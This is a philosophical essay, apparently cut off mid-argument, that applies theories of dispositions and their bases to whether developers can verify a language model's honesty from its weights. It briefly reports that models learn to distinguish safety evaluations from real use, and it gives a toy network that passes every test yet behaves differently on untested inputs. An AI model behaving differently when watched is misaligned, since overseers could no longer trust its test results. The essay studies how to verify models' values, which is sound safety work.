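# Categorical bases of dispositions and the verification of AI values from model weights

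## Dispositions, their bases, and the parts of a language model

In metaphysics, a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile thing, for example, would break if struck, and a soluble thing would dissolve in water. Character traits such as honesty and courage are also dispositions. Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition needs a basis, meaning some further property that explains it. Many hold that a fragile thing is fragile because of a feature that is not itself a disposition, such as the arrangement of its atoms. Others think that some dispositions, perhaps those of electrons, have no further basis.

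The dispute has a counterpart in artificial intelligence. A language model is a computer program that continues text, and such programs now answer questions, write software and act on their users' behalf. Suppose that one of them behaves honestly in every test its developers run. It will still meet situations that no test contained. Models are also learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), BISI's summary of the international assessment of the same name. But the developers also have a complete record of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Can they work out from the weights what the model would do in situations they haven't tested?

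### The vase and its atoms

A glass vase is fragile, meaning it is disposed to shatter when knocked or dropped. The circumstance that triggers a disposition, here the knock or fall, is its *stimulus*, and the response, here the shattering, is its *manifestation*. The vase is fragile even if it stands on a desk for a century without shattering. Crane (1995), in his introduction to *Dispositions: A Debate*, traces most of the philosophical trouble with dispositions to the fact that they may never manifest, and he illustrates this with an example from D. H. Mellor. Engineers take precautions at nuclear power stations because the fuel is disposed to explode in certain conditions, and it would be absurd to say that the precautions have no basis until one fails.

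A *categorical property* is a property that is not itself a disposition, usually one of shape, structure or arrangement. The 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives roundness as a clear case but finds no agreed account of what the clear cases have in common. Philosophers traditionally held that only dispositions imply statements about what would happen under given conditions. Mellor replied that triangularity, which looks as categorical as any property, also implies such a statement, because anyone who correctly counted a triangular thing's corners would get three.

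When the vase falls and breaks, one can explain the breaking by the fall and the vase's fragility. One can also explain it without mentioning fragility, by the fall and the vase's irregular atomic structure. That structure is the *causal basis* of the fragility. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* gives a workable definition: P is a causal basis of the disposition to M in circumstances C if, whenever a thing with P is in C and does M, its having P and its being in C together causally explain why it does M. The definition doesn't require P to be categorical, or even distinct from the disposition. A disposition with no causal basis distinct from itself is called *bare*, and philosophers dispute whether any exist.

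### The conditional analysis and Lewis's repair

In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to explain solubility with the rule that a thing that has been put into water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't apply to a lump of sugar that is never put into water. Later philosophers used counterfactual conditionals, which state what would happen if something were the case. They arrived at the *simple conditional analysis*, on which a thing is disposed to M in circumstances C if and only if it would M if it were in C. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis.

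Finks, mimics and masks are counterexamples to the simple conditional analysis of dispositions. A *fink* changes the disposition at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin's device, for example, makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, and a fuse can do the reverse by making a live wire dead when touched. A *mimic* produces the response in a thing that lacks the disposition, as when an angel would shatter a sturdy gold chalice if anyone dropped it. A *mask* blocks the response while the disposition remains, as packing material does for a fragile cup. A tester who saw only the responses would call the dead wire live, the chalice fragile and the packed cup sturdy.

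Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, kept the conditional but tied it to a property inside the object. He imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, which are plainly fragile. Lewis held that dispositions are *intrinsic*, meaning that a thing has them in virtue of itself alone. Two duplicates under the same laws of nature therefore have the same dispositions, even if something protects one of them. This principle conflicts with the simple analysis, which implies that the sorcerer's glass is not fragile, and Lewis found the principle more convincing.

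Lewis built the replacement in stages. Suppose that the object x has an intrinsic property B, receives the stimulus, and keeps B long enough for it to take effect. A fuse is then no longer a counterexample, because a fuse works by removing B. But B might be a glass's colour, which has nothing to do with breaking, so the analysis must also require that B and the stimulus jointly cause the response. This would still count a glass as fragile if it had half of what fragility needs and would acquire the other half only on impact. Lewis therefore required an "x-complete" cause, which includes every contributing property intrinsic to x but may omit events outside x. The finished analysis is as follows.

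> A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B until some later time t′, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

A live wire with a fuse now correctly counts as live, because it has free electrons and would conduct if it still had them when a conductor touched it.

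Masks are harder for Lewis's analysis, because the packed cup keeps its atomic structure throughout the fall and still does not break. Lewis answered by writing the exception into the stimulus, so that a poison is a substance that kills if someone swallows it without the antidote, and he suspected that the rest was a difference in book-keeping. The two versions of the Stanford entry differ on mimics, apparently because they use different examples. The earlier version treats mimics as solved, since nothing intrinsic to the chalice helps the angel shatter it. The 2018 revision uses a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, prompting a man who hates styrofoam to tear it apart. The dish's own microstructure helps cause its destruction, so Lewis's condition seems to count the dish as disposed to break. Busck Gundersen (2017) assessed a range of defences and concluded that none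 saves Lewis's analysis, whereas *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) reformulates it to try to handle masks.

Lewis also refused to call B a "categorical basis", because philosophers who identify a disposition with its basis would then have to say that the disposition is its own non-dispositional ground. The term "causal basis" does not commit them to this.

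### Architecture, weights and activations

The *architecture* of a language model specifies its computation, including how many layers it has and which quantities feed into which operations. The *weights* are the numbers in this computation that are set by training, and a large model has billions of them. They typically start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Fine-tuning* alters the resulting weights through further training on a narrower selection of material, such as examples of good answers.

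When someone types a question, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights and applies some further operations to the results. The intermediate numbers are the *activations*. A single unit with two weights, 2 and −1, is enough to show the difference. On the input (3, 1) it computes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. On the input (1, 4) it computes 2×1 − 1×4 = −2. The 5 and the −2 are activations, and they differ because the inputs differ. The weights are 2 and −1 on both occasions, because answering a question reads the weights and never writes to them. (The usual architecture, the transformer, also computes "attention weights" afresh for each input. Despite the name, these are activations.)

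At the end of the pass the model has a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*Sampling* means drawing one token according to these probabilities. The operator sets the temperature T, and a low T makes the most likely token almost certain to be drawn. The program adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. Two runs on the same question with the same weights can therefore produce different answers. The *system prompt* is text that the deployer places before the conversation, such as an instruction to act as a patient tutor. Because it is part of the input, it changes the activations but not the weights. A developer who wants a more cautious model can write caution into the system prompt or train it into the weights, and the resulting behavior may look similar.

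Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this division with the older distinction in the philosophy of mind between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. That belief is dispositional because it is usually inactive but available, whereas a judgment the person is making at this moment is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. The mapping is rough, but it explains why someone who wants to know a model's standing values would examine the weights rather than the activations recorded during one conversation, which are specific to that conversation.

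### Values as dispositions

A shop assistant who values honesty hands back the extra note when a customer overpays by mistake. She would also own up to breaking a jar and tell a customer that the cheaper kettle is just as good. She is honest even on days when none of this comes up. Calling her honesty a disposition means that it consists in a tendency to act in these ways across many situations, including ones that never arise. Philosophers call a disposition with several pairs of stimulus and manifestation "multi-track". Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, similarly describes belief as being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

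A model's value disposition, likewise, is its tendency to favour certain ends or principles across many situations, including untested ones. Because the model's outputs are sampled, this tendency is probabilistic. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson allowed for this in their 1982 definition of a causal basis, which requires the basis of a probabilistic disposition only to suffice for the relevant chance of the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses an account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, which drops the single conditional and says that a thing is disposed to M in C if it would M in a suitable proportion of fully specified cases of C. A test score measures something close to that proportion. The account and the score share a weakness, because there are infinitely many cases and no obvious way to weight them, and a test contains only the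 ones somebody chose.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that every viable "narrow" dispositionalist theory of belief and desire implies that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have both. Eric Schwitzgebel's broader theory also includes experiences in the usual profile of a believer, and a system with only part of that profile would be a borderline case. A developer who wants to predict a system's conduct does not need to settle this dispute, since a tendency to favour some ends over others is enough.

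*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes the formula v = C(P, E), where v is the set of values that shows in a model's answers, P is the latent value disposition left by training, and E is the environment, which includes the system prompt and cues in the situation. C is the way the model generates its answer, from answering at once to reasoning step by step. In the vocabulary of dispositions, E supplies the stimulus and v is the manifestation. P could be either the disposition or its basis, and the formula does not distinguish them. The paper describes C as probably nonlinear and approximates it with a linear function near a neutral starting point. The approximation may work well for small changes to the prompt, but it is a poor guide to environments far from the starting point, which tests are most likely to have missed.

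*EigenBench* (2025) tried to separate the model's influence on its answers from the prompt's. It crossed five language models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate) and computed a trust score, its measure of how well the answers fit a given set of values, for each of the 25 combinations. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. The paper takes the 21% as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. The split depends on the choice of personas, however, and with five milder ones the model would probably have explained a larger share. The persona's effect also depends on the weights, because they determine how a model responds to an instruction to be utilitarian.

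### Existence, inference and access

Asking whether the weights can settle what the tests leave open involves three separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

A model's honesty obviously has a basis in a thin sense, since we can take Lewis's B to be the complete set of weights. Lewis pointed out that the equivalent choice fails for glass, because a glass whose whole inner state is held fixed while something strikes it will never bend, crack or break. A model's weights do stay fixed while it answers, and together with the prompt and the sampling they produce the answer. But the same weights are also the basis of the model's spelling and arithmetic, so we learn nothing about honesty by identifying them as its basis. It would be more informative to find a narrower structure that plays the same role in many different situations. The model might instead have a patchwork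 of local habits that happens to give honest answers on all the tests, which would give us no reason to expect honesty in the next situation.

Chalmers recalls a problem that Lewis posed in 1974 about a man called Karl: given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson's version of the problem gave the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. A tester who sees only a model's inputs and outputs is in Davidson's position, while a developer with the weights is in Lewis's, with every physical fact that could matter but the problem still unsolved. Running the model on a new situation only adds another test and does not solve the problem. Knowing the basis reveals the disposition only if it supports conclusions about situations in which nobody has run the model, just as knowing a crystal's chemistry lets one say that it would dissolve in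 water even if it has never been near any.

People handled glass with care long before anyone could examine its atomic structure, the basis of its fragility, though knowing that structure would have been informative. For language models, the attempt to find and read the basis is called *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a system's internal mechanisms. Chalmers warns that detecting concepts is not enough for safety, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether a system represents the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even a whole proposition may be represented as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. An inspector who finds honesty represented in a model still has to find out whether the model aims at it or only has the concept.

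## Does every disposition need a basis? Armstrong's rubber band and Mumford's electron

Searching a model's weights for the source of its honesty makes sense only if the honesty has a separate source. David Armstrong thought that every disposition must have one, and that it must be categorical. Stephen Mumford and others have argued that there are exceptions in physics. An electron repels other electrons, yet it seems to have nothing inside it that could explain why. If a model's values were like the electron's charge, an inspector would find no source for them in the weights.

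### The unstretched rubber band

The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Armstrong with the first real argument against bare dispositions, published in 1968. Other philosophers had simply dismissed bare dispositions as unscientific. Armstrong's example is a rubber band that has stretched and sprung back every time anyone pulled it, and that now lies in a drawer. Everyone would say that it is still elastic, and Armstrong asked what entitles us to say so.

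1. The band stretched and sprang back whenever someone pulled it, so it was elastic at those times.
2. Its categorical properties, such as its shape and the arrangement of its molecules, have not changed since.
3. Therefore it is still elastic.

Step 3 follows only if elasticity cannot disappear while the categorical properties stay the same. Armstrong concluded that a necessary connection must hold between the disposition and some categorical property of the band, and that only a categorical basis could provide one. Without that connection, we would have no reason to think that the band in the drawer is elastic, or that things in general keep their dispositions when nobody is testing them, which is absurd.

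Armstrong had another argument. "If someone pulled this band, it would stretch" is true of the band now, while it lies in a drawer, so something in the world must make it true now. Since nobody is stretching the band, Armstrong thought this must be an actual, non-dispositional state of the band, even if all we know about that state is that it is responsible for the stretching. The step from "actual" to "non-dispositional" is weak, because someone who believes in bare dispositions can say that the elasticity is itself an actual property, which the band has even when nobody is stretching it.

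### Mellor's replies

In 1974, D. H. Mellor objected that the rubber band argument, if it worked at all, would prove more than Armstrong wanted. The band's elasticity rests on its polymer chains, long molecules that uncoil when the band is stretched and coil up again afterwards. Even if every disposition has some categorical basis, the same chains, in the same arrangement, could be the basis of a different disposition tomorrow, and the elasticity would be gone. To rule that out, Armstrong would need a necessary tie between elasticity and its actual basis, but he didn't believe in such ties. He later held that brittleness is a certain microstructure only as a matter of fact, and that some other property could have played the same role.

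Mellor also denied that the inference needs a guarantee of this kind. We assume without special argument that the band keeps its shape and its molecules while the drawer is shut, and he thought we could assume the same about its elasticity. Any conclusion about what nobody is observing goes beyond the evidence, and philosophers since David Hume have struggled to justify such conclusions without assuming that the unobserved resembles the observed. Mellor thought that Armstrong's worry was just this general problem, known as the problem of induction. A sceptic who doubts the elasticity on these grounds should also doubt step 2.

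A necessary connection between polymer chains and elasticity might explain the rubber band's past behaviour, but we would still have to rely on the past to predict what the band will do next. The connection would have to hold tomorrow as well as today, and the only evidence that it will is that things have behaved regularly so far. *Necessary connections and the problem of induction* (2011) calls it tempting to think that necessary connections would help with induction, because on a Humean view, which allows no such connections, the regularity of the universe is a brute and inexplicable fact.

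Despite Mellor's replies, examining the band's structure is still useful in practice. A band left on a sunny windowsill goes brittle because light and oxygen alter its chains, and a chemist could detect the change without pulling on the band. The change is good evidence about the band's elasticity, though it isn't the necessary connection Armstrong was after.

### The knocked glass

Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson gave another argument in 1982 that dispositions need a basis. They started from determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. Suppose our world is deterministic and someone knocks a glass. If the glass doesn't break, they said, it clearly isn't fragile. If it does break, determinism implies that some earlier condition was causally sufficient for the breaking. So the fragility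 of a glass in a deterministic world must have a causal basis.

A fragile cup can survive a fall in a deterministic world if packing protects it, which is a problem for the first half of this argument. The second half has a more serious gap. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson define a causal basis as a property of the object, but determinism doesn't settle where the sufficient condition is. As the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the condition could be a property of some other object, or a long chain of events stretching back into the glass's history. In the example of the gold chalice that an angel would shatter if it were dropped, the sufficient cause of the shattering would be the angel.

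Jennifer McKitrick, who defends the possibility of bare dispositions, found two further problems. First, determinism doesn't imply that every event has a cause. David Lewis defined determinism as the condition that no two worlds obeying the actual laws can match up to some moment and then diverge. A world could meet that condition even if some of its events merely followed one another in a fixed order, without causing one another. Second, even if the operative cause is a property of the glass, that property might be the fragility itself. To rule this out, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson need a separate thesis, that a disposition is never identical with its causal basis. They argued for this thesis, but their argument doesn't rely on determinism.

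### Two beads and a brute difference

Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar argued in 1998 that bare dispositions conflict with what disposition statements mean. They used the simple conditional analysis and Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals. On that account, "if this were struck, it would break" is true if the object breaks in the possible situations most like the actual one except that something strikes it. Smith and Stoljar knew about the counterexamples to the simple analysis but thought these made no difference to the argument.

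A simplified example shows the central worry in their argument. Two beads are subject to the same laws and are alike in size, material and every other non-dispositional respect. One is disposed to glow when warmed, the other isn't, and the disposition is bare. Nobody has ever warmed either of them. In the situations most similar to actuality in which someone warms the first bead, it must glow, while in the most similar situations in which someone warms the second, it must stay dark. But the facts we would normally use to judge similarity are the same for both beads, so the glowing situation would have to be closer to actuality for the first bead without any further fact to explain why. Smith and Stoljar found this unacceptable and concluded that there are no bare dispositions.

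McKitrick (2003), in *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions*, considered Smith and Stoljar's complaint that such dispositions would make for "barely true" counterfactuals, and found no reason to deny that bare dispositions are possible. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she replied that the brute similarity does not follow, and that even if it did, it would be less of a problem than they think. Someone who already accepts that a thing can have a disposition regardless of its other properties has no reason to be shocked that situations can be similar because of dispositions alone. I find this persuasive as far as it goes. If the first bead's disposition is a real property, then a situation in which the bead keeps that property and glows resembles the actual one in a definite respect. Insisting that only non-dispositional respects count assumes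 that bare dispositions are not real features of things, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

None of these arguments, Armstrong's included, rules out bare dispositions, but as the same entry notes, that alone is a poor reason to believe they are possible. Their defenders would make a better case by giving an example of one.

### Mumford's electron

The favourite candidates for dispositions without a basis come from particle physics. Philosophers had used versions of the argument for decades before Mumford's version of 2006, which he called the Ungrounded Argument. The 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes his version as the most powerful. With its assumptions written out, his argument is as follows.

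1. Some particles, such as electrons and quarks, are simple, meaning that they have no parts.
2. The properties of these particles, such as charge, mass and spin, are dispositions.
3. If a disposition has a ground, the ground lies in the properties of the thing's parts.
4. Therefore the charge, mass and spin of an electron have no ground.

If this is sound, bare dispositions are everywhere, because everything around us contains electrons.

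George Molnar supported premise 1 with experimental results in which electrons and quarks behave like points, with no internal structure. Physicists look for structure by firing particles at a target and checking whether they scatter as they would from a point. In the late 1960s they used this method to discover that the proton, which had once seemed elementary, has smaller constituents. They have found none in the electron. But experiments can show only that no parts have appeared at the energies reached so far, so electrons and quarks may still turn out to have parts, as the proton did.

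If electrons turned out to have parts, we could restate the argument about the parts, provided that the division stops somewhere. If it never stops, and every particle has smaller particles inside it, Premise 1 is false, but the bases might still be dispositions at every level. Simon Blackburn argued that a world with dispositions all the way down is incoherent if we understand disposition claims in terms of possible worlds. Richard Holton answered by constructing a model of such a world, and concluded that the idea is strange but coherent.

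The argument can also be used more modestly, to show only that bare dispositions are possible. *Categoricalism*, the view that all properties, or at least all fundamental ones, are categorical, typically implies that bare dispositions are impossible. To refute that claim, the argument needs an electron without parts to be possible, not actual. Molnar's evidence would then matter less, although the other premises would still need support.

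Premise 2 is plausible for charge. When physicists call a particle negatively charged, they mean that it attracts positive charges and repels negative ones, and it is hard to see what else they could mean. Mass is less clear. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives massiveness, along with triangularity, as an example of a property that seems categorical. But a thing's mass shows in how it resists acceleration and attracts other things, which sounds dispositional. P. F. Strawson counted mass, force, impenetrability and charge among the most basic properties in physics, and thought they all looked thoroughly dispositional.

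Neil Williams has questioned how much we can conclude from this. He argued that physicists describe electrons in dispositional terms because they can study an electron only by bombarding it and watching how it reacts. That method can reveal only dispositions, whether or not the electron has other properties. Similarly, a tester who sees only a model's inputs and outputs would be wrong to conclude that the model has no weights.

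Armstrong had his own reason for rejecting premise 2. If the fragility of a glass that never breaks were an irreducible property, it would point towards a breaking that never happens, and Armstrong thought no real property could be related to something that doesn't exist. In his view, calling the glass fragile is a convenient way of saying what follows from its categorical properties and the laws of nature. Toby Handfield objected that Armstrong's laws have the same feature, because Armstrong took them to be relations of necessity between properties, and they too concern events that never happen.

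I think premise 3 is the weakest. It is in effect a stipulation about what counts as a ground, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Williams pointed out that if a particle has no parts, this shows only that its dispositions are not grounded in the arrangement of its parts. They might still depend on categorical properties of the whole particle. The ordinary notion of a causal basis allows this, since Lewis required only that the basis be an intrinsic property of the thing. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody has any idea what the electron's extra property would be like, and that we shouldn't believe in one just to save categoricalism. Williams thinks there are good metaphysical reasons to believe in it. Physics won't settle the dispute, because particles with and without the extra property could behave identically in every experiment.

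Humeans can also reply that part of the explanation lies outside the electron. On the traditional Humean picture, the world consists of categorical properties spread over space and time, and the laws of nature are certain regularities in how they are arranged. An electron is then disposed to repel other electrons because it has a certain quality and because, throughout the world, things with that quality repel one another. The disposition has a ground, though not in the electron's parts, so premise 3 is false.

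This reply implies that if laws are only regularities, charge could have behaved the way mass does and still have been charge. Its nature, which philosophers call its *quiddity*, puts no limits on what a charged thing does. Robert Black summed up Lewis's version by saying that a fundamental quality amounts to little more than being itself and being distinct from other qualities. Philosophers who believe that properties are essentially dispositional find this unintelligible. Quiddities are also peculiar as grounds for dispositions, because someone who knew the electron's quiddity but not the laws would not know how the electron behaves.

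Therefore, unless one accepts the Ungrounded Argument's restriction on what counts as a ground, it doesn't show that the dispositions of electrons are bare. It does show that the claim that there is a categorical basis at every level is a substantial philosophical one, which science alone doesn't establish. According to the 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, philosophers still disagree about whether all dispositions have distinct bases, but widely agree that at least some do.

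### Why the argument does not reach a network

These philosophers were not writing about computer programs, so what follows about language models is my inference from their arguments. Mumford's argument applies only to things with no parts. A language model has layers, units within the layers, and billions of weights, all of which engineers can list, so Premise 1 is false of it. Even if the argument works for electrons, it gives no reason to believe that a model's honesty is bare.

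One can also ask what it would take for a model's honesty to be bare. By analogy with the beads, there would have to be two models with the same weights, running on the same program, with the same settings, such that one was disposed to answer a certain question honestly and the other wasn't. The way a model computes its answers leaves no room for this. Write W for the weights, x for everything the model receives as input, and f for the program that combines them, including the sampling temperature. The probabilities of the possible outputs are then

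p = f(W, x)

and if two models share f and W, they have the same p for every x, including every x that nobody has ever tried. Philosophers say that one kind of property *supervenes* on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. A model's dispositions to produce outputs supervene on its weights and its program. The converse doesn't hold, since one can swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, and get a different list of weights that computes exactly the same outputs.

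The mention of the program is essential. Lewis's principle about duplicates assumes the same laws of nature, because an exact duplicate of a glass vase might bounce off the floor in a world with different laws. The program plays a similar role for weights. The unit with weights 2 and −1 gives 5 on the input (3, 1), but the same weights would give −1×3 + 2×1 = −1 under a program that paired them with the inputs in reverse order.

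Supervenience guarantees only the thin basis, which is the complete set of weights together with the program. If researchers look for a part of the network responsible for honesty and fail to find one, they shouldn't conclude that the honesty is bare. Much more likely, the basis is spread over many weights that also have other functions, or they looked in the wrong place.

The determinism argument has a similar gap when applied to AI models. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, its answer has a sufficient cause, but that cause may not be in the weights, because the company might have put a separate filter between the model and the user. An inspector looking for the basis of the refusals has to check whether the model or the filter produced them.

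### What an unchanged file guarantees

Suppose developers tested a model yesterday, found it honest, and want to know today whether it still is. They can compare the checksums of yesterday's and today's weight files. These are short strings of characters calculated from the files, and they would almost certainly differ if even one weight had changed. If the checksums match, the developers can argue, much as Armstrong did about the rubber band, that because the model gave honest answers yesterday and its weights haven't changed, it's still disposed to give honest answers to those questions today.

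This version of the inference is stronger than Armstrong's. Mellor objected that even if elasticity must have a categorical basis, the same basis might go with a different disposition tomorrow. The network's disposition is tied more closely to its basis, because p = f(W, x) gives the same result whenever f, W and x are the same. We still have to assume that the computer will keep multiplying and adding as it did yesterday, but this is the general problem of induction, which developers don't need to solve before releasing a model.

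In practice, the inference can fail in ordinary ways. The operator may have edited the system prompt, which changes x, or raised the temperature, which changes f. Companies also often make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely, and the compressed file is a different W. Even an identical file can give slightly different results on different hardware, because computers round intermediate sums and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Developers can check for all of these, but a checksum of the weights won't reveal a new system prompt.

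If a model's weights file hasn't changed since yesterday, its chance of answering a question dishonestly hasn't changed either, but we can't infer what that chance is from the file being unchanged. Even if the model answered the question honestly in all of 100 independent runs yesterday, the chance of a dishonest answer could be as high as 3%, because a model with that chance would answer honestly 100 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

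What about questions that nobody asked yesterday? Here the unchanged file doesn't help at all. Consider two tiny networks that each take a number and return a number:

A(x) = x

B(x) = x − 2 · max(0, x − 100)

Network B has an extra unit that outputs 0 for any input up to 100, and the excess over 100 for anything larger. A tester who tries a thousand numbers between 0 and 100 will see the two networks agree every time, but on the input 150, A returns 150 and B returns 50. If the tester has B and checks that its file hasn't changed overnight, they have excellent evidence that it will return 40 for 40, as it did yesterday. They have no evidence about what it returns for 150, although that answer was also fixed yesterday.

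Armstrong's argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns the same pull on the same band at a different time. The difficulty arises for rubber when the stimulus changes. A band that has always sprung back at room temperature may snap if stretched at −80 °C, and nobody could predict this just from knowing that its molecules haven't changed since the last test.

Knowing what a rubber band's molecules are might tell us how it will behave in conditions nobody has tested. A chemist who understands how polymer chains uncoil can predict that the band will become much harder to stretch once the chains are nearly straight, and that below a certain temperature the chains can't move past one another and the rubber turns glassy. Both predictions come from a theory that connects the structure to the band's behaviour, and neither relies on the structure being the same as yesterday.

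The same is true of B. Someone who reads its weights will find the threshold of 100 and the factor of −2, and can calculate the output for 150 on paper. With a network this small, reading the weights settles what the tests left open. A language model has billions of weights, and its inputs are texts rather than single numbers, so nobody can simply look for the threshold at which it stops being honest. The weights fix the answer in both cases, but for the language model we would need something like the chemist's theory to extract it without running the model.

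When a developer says that a model is safe because the weights it released are the ones it tested, it is therefore easy to confuse the claim that the model hasn't changed since the tests with the claim that the tests were representative of what users will do with it. A matching checksum is very good evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the second.

### Is a weight categorical?

Armstrong held that the basis of every disposition is categorical, and at first glance a model's weights seem to be such a basis. A weights file is a long list of numbers, and numbers have no tendency to do anything. On this view, the list would be the categorical basis of the model's disposition to be honest, just as the arrangement of atoms is the basis of fragility.

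It's less clear that a weight is categorical when we ask what it is in a working computer. In one kind of memory chip it is a pattern of electric charge in tiny cells, and on a hard disk it is a pattern of magnetisation. Each counts as the weight 2 because the program will multiply an incoming number by 2 when it reads the pattern, and that sounds like a disposition. The charge in the cells is the charge of electrons, which may itself be entirely dispositional. Armstrong once conceded that we can ask whether even the molecular bonds that philosophers cite as the basis of fragility are dispositional, since to say that two atoms are bonded is partly to say how they would behave if something pulled them apart.

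Some philosophers would reject the choice. C. B. Martin and John Heil held that every property is both dispositional and qualitative, a position now known as the *powerful qualities* view. Critics object that it doesn't explain how one property can be both, and its defenders are still working on an answer. Mellor, in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, criticised the usual distinction between categorical and dispositional properties. He also concluded there that temperature is a real property but fragility isn't, which would be odd if fragility were disqualified for being dispositional.

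An inspector doesn't need to know who is right. Suppose each weight is a disposition of the hardware to multiply by a certain number. The model's honesty would then rest on billions of small dispositions, each quite different from honesty. Since a causal basis need not be categorical, these dispositions would still be a basis distinct from the honesty itself, so the honesty wouldn't be bare.

The inspector does need a way to learn the basis without triggering the manifestation. This makes an electron's charge a poor case, since we learn about it by putting the electron near other charges and seeing what happens. Model weights suit inspection better. Developers can copy them from a file without asking the model a question, and so without putting it in the situation they are worried about. Reading a memory chip does trigger a disposition of its cells, because in the most common kind of chip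 the circuit has to drain a cell's charge to sense it and then write it back. But this manifests the cell's disposition to discharge, not any disposition the model has to lie.

The debate about quiddities has one practical lesson. If a property's nature doesn't determine its effects, then predicting those effects requires knowing the laws as well as the property. A bare list of weights is like this, whether or not any fundamental property is. Someone who had the numbers without the program couldn't tell which weights multiply which inputs, and so couldn't predict how the model would answer. An outside auditor who wants to check a developer's claims from the weights should therefore ask for the code that runs them, along with the sampling settings and the system prompt that users will get.

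## Fragile objects and the relation between a disposition and its basis

A glass vase and a house of cards are both fragile, but for different reasons. The vase shatters when knocked because its atoms are arranged irregularly. The house of cards falls because its cards only lean on one another, and tin cards would fall just as easily. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also mentions things that are fragile because the bonds between their molecules are weak. Every fragile thing may therefore have a basis, even though fragile things don't all share the same one.

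David Armstrong held that a disposition is the same property as its basis. Stephen Mumford thinks this is true only case by case, so that this vase's fragility is its atomic structure and the fragility of that house of cards is the way its cards lean. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held that a disposition and its basis are different properties, and that fragility is the property of having some structure or other that makes a thing break easily. The disagreement matters to someone who has found the basis of honesty in one language model and wants to check another, since only Armstrong's view gives a reason to expect the same structure again.

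### Armstrong's identity

Armstrong's most direct argument starts from what the word "brittleness" means.

1. By definition, brittleness is the property that plays a certain causal role, roughly that of making a thing break when something strikes it.
2. As a matter of fact, a certain microstructure plays that role.
3. Therefore brittleness is that microstructure.

He compared the case to genetics, in a passage that Max Kistler discusses in *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, a chapter of *The Material Mind*. Genes are by definition whatever plays the main causal role in passing on hereditary characteristics. Biologists found that sections of DNA do this, so genes are sections of DNA. It would be odd to say that an organism has genes in addition to its DNA. Crane explains that Armstrong argued in the same way about the mind. A mental state is by definition a state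 apt to bring about certain behaviour, and if brain states bring it about, then mental states are brain states.

The identity theory is economical because it needs only one kind of property. It also easily explains how fragility can cause a vase to break, since it identifies the fragility with the microstructure that causes the breaking.

The house of cards is a problem for the view that a disposition is identical with its basis. If fragility is the vase's irregular atomic structure, and fragility is also the leaning arrangement of the cards, then the atomic structure is the leaning arrangement, because two things identical with a third are identical with each other. That conclusion is false. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* for cases like this, where one disposition has different bases in different things.

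An identity theorist can answer that "fragile" is a loose word for a family of similar properties, as John Heil has argued. Fragility in glass would be one property, identical to one structure, and fragility in card houses would be another. This removes the contradiction, but the vase and the card house then share no single property of fragility. It is also unclear how finely to divide fragility, since two vases made of different glass may break for slightly different reasons.

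Another option, which Jonathan Cohen defended in 2002, is to identify fragility with the disjunction of all its possible bases, the property of having an irregular atomic structure, or weak molecular bonds, or leaning parts, and so on. Nobody could write out this list in advance. The only evident reason to add a new structure would be that things with that structure break easily, so one would need to understand the role before compiling the list.

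### The argument from rigid designation

The argument from multiple realisation depends on there being different kinds of fragile thing. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson had another argument, which would work even if every fragile object had the same microstructure. It relies on Saul Kripke's idea of a *rigid designator*, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented them.

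Kripke showed that an identity between two rigid designators is necessary if true. Franklin might not have invented bifocals, but he could not have been anyone other than himself, whatever name we use for him. Let "M" name the microstructure that actually makes things brittle.

1. "Brittleness" and "M" are both rigid designators.
2. So if brittleness is M, then brittleness is M in every possible world where it exists.
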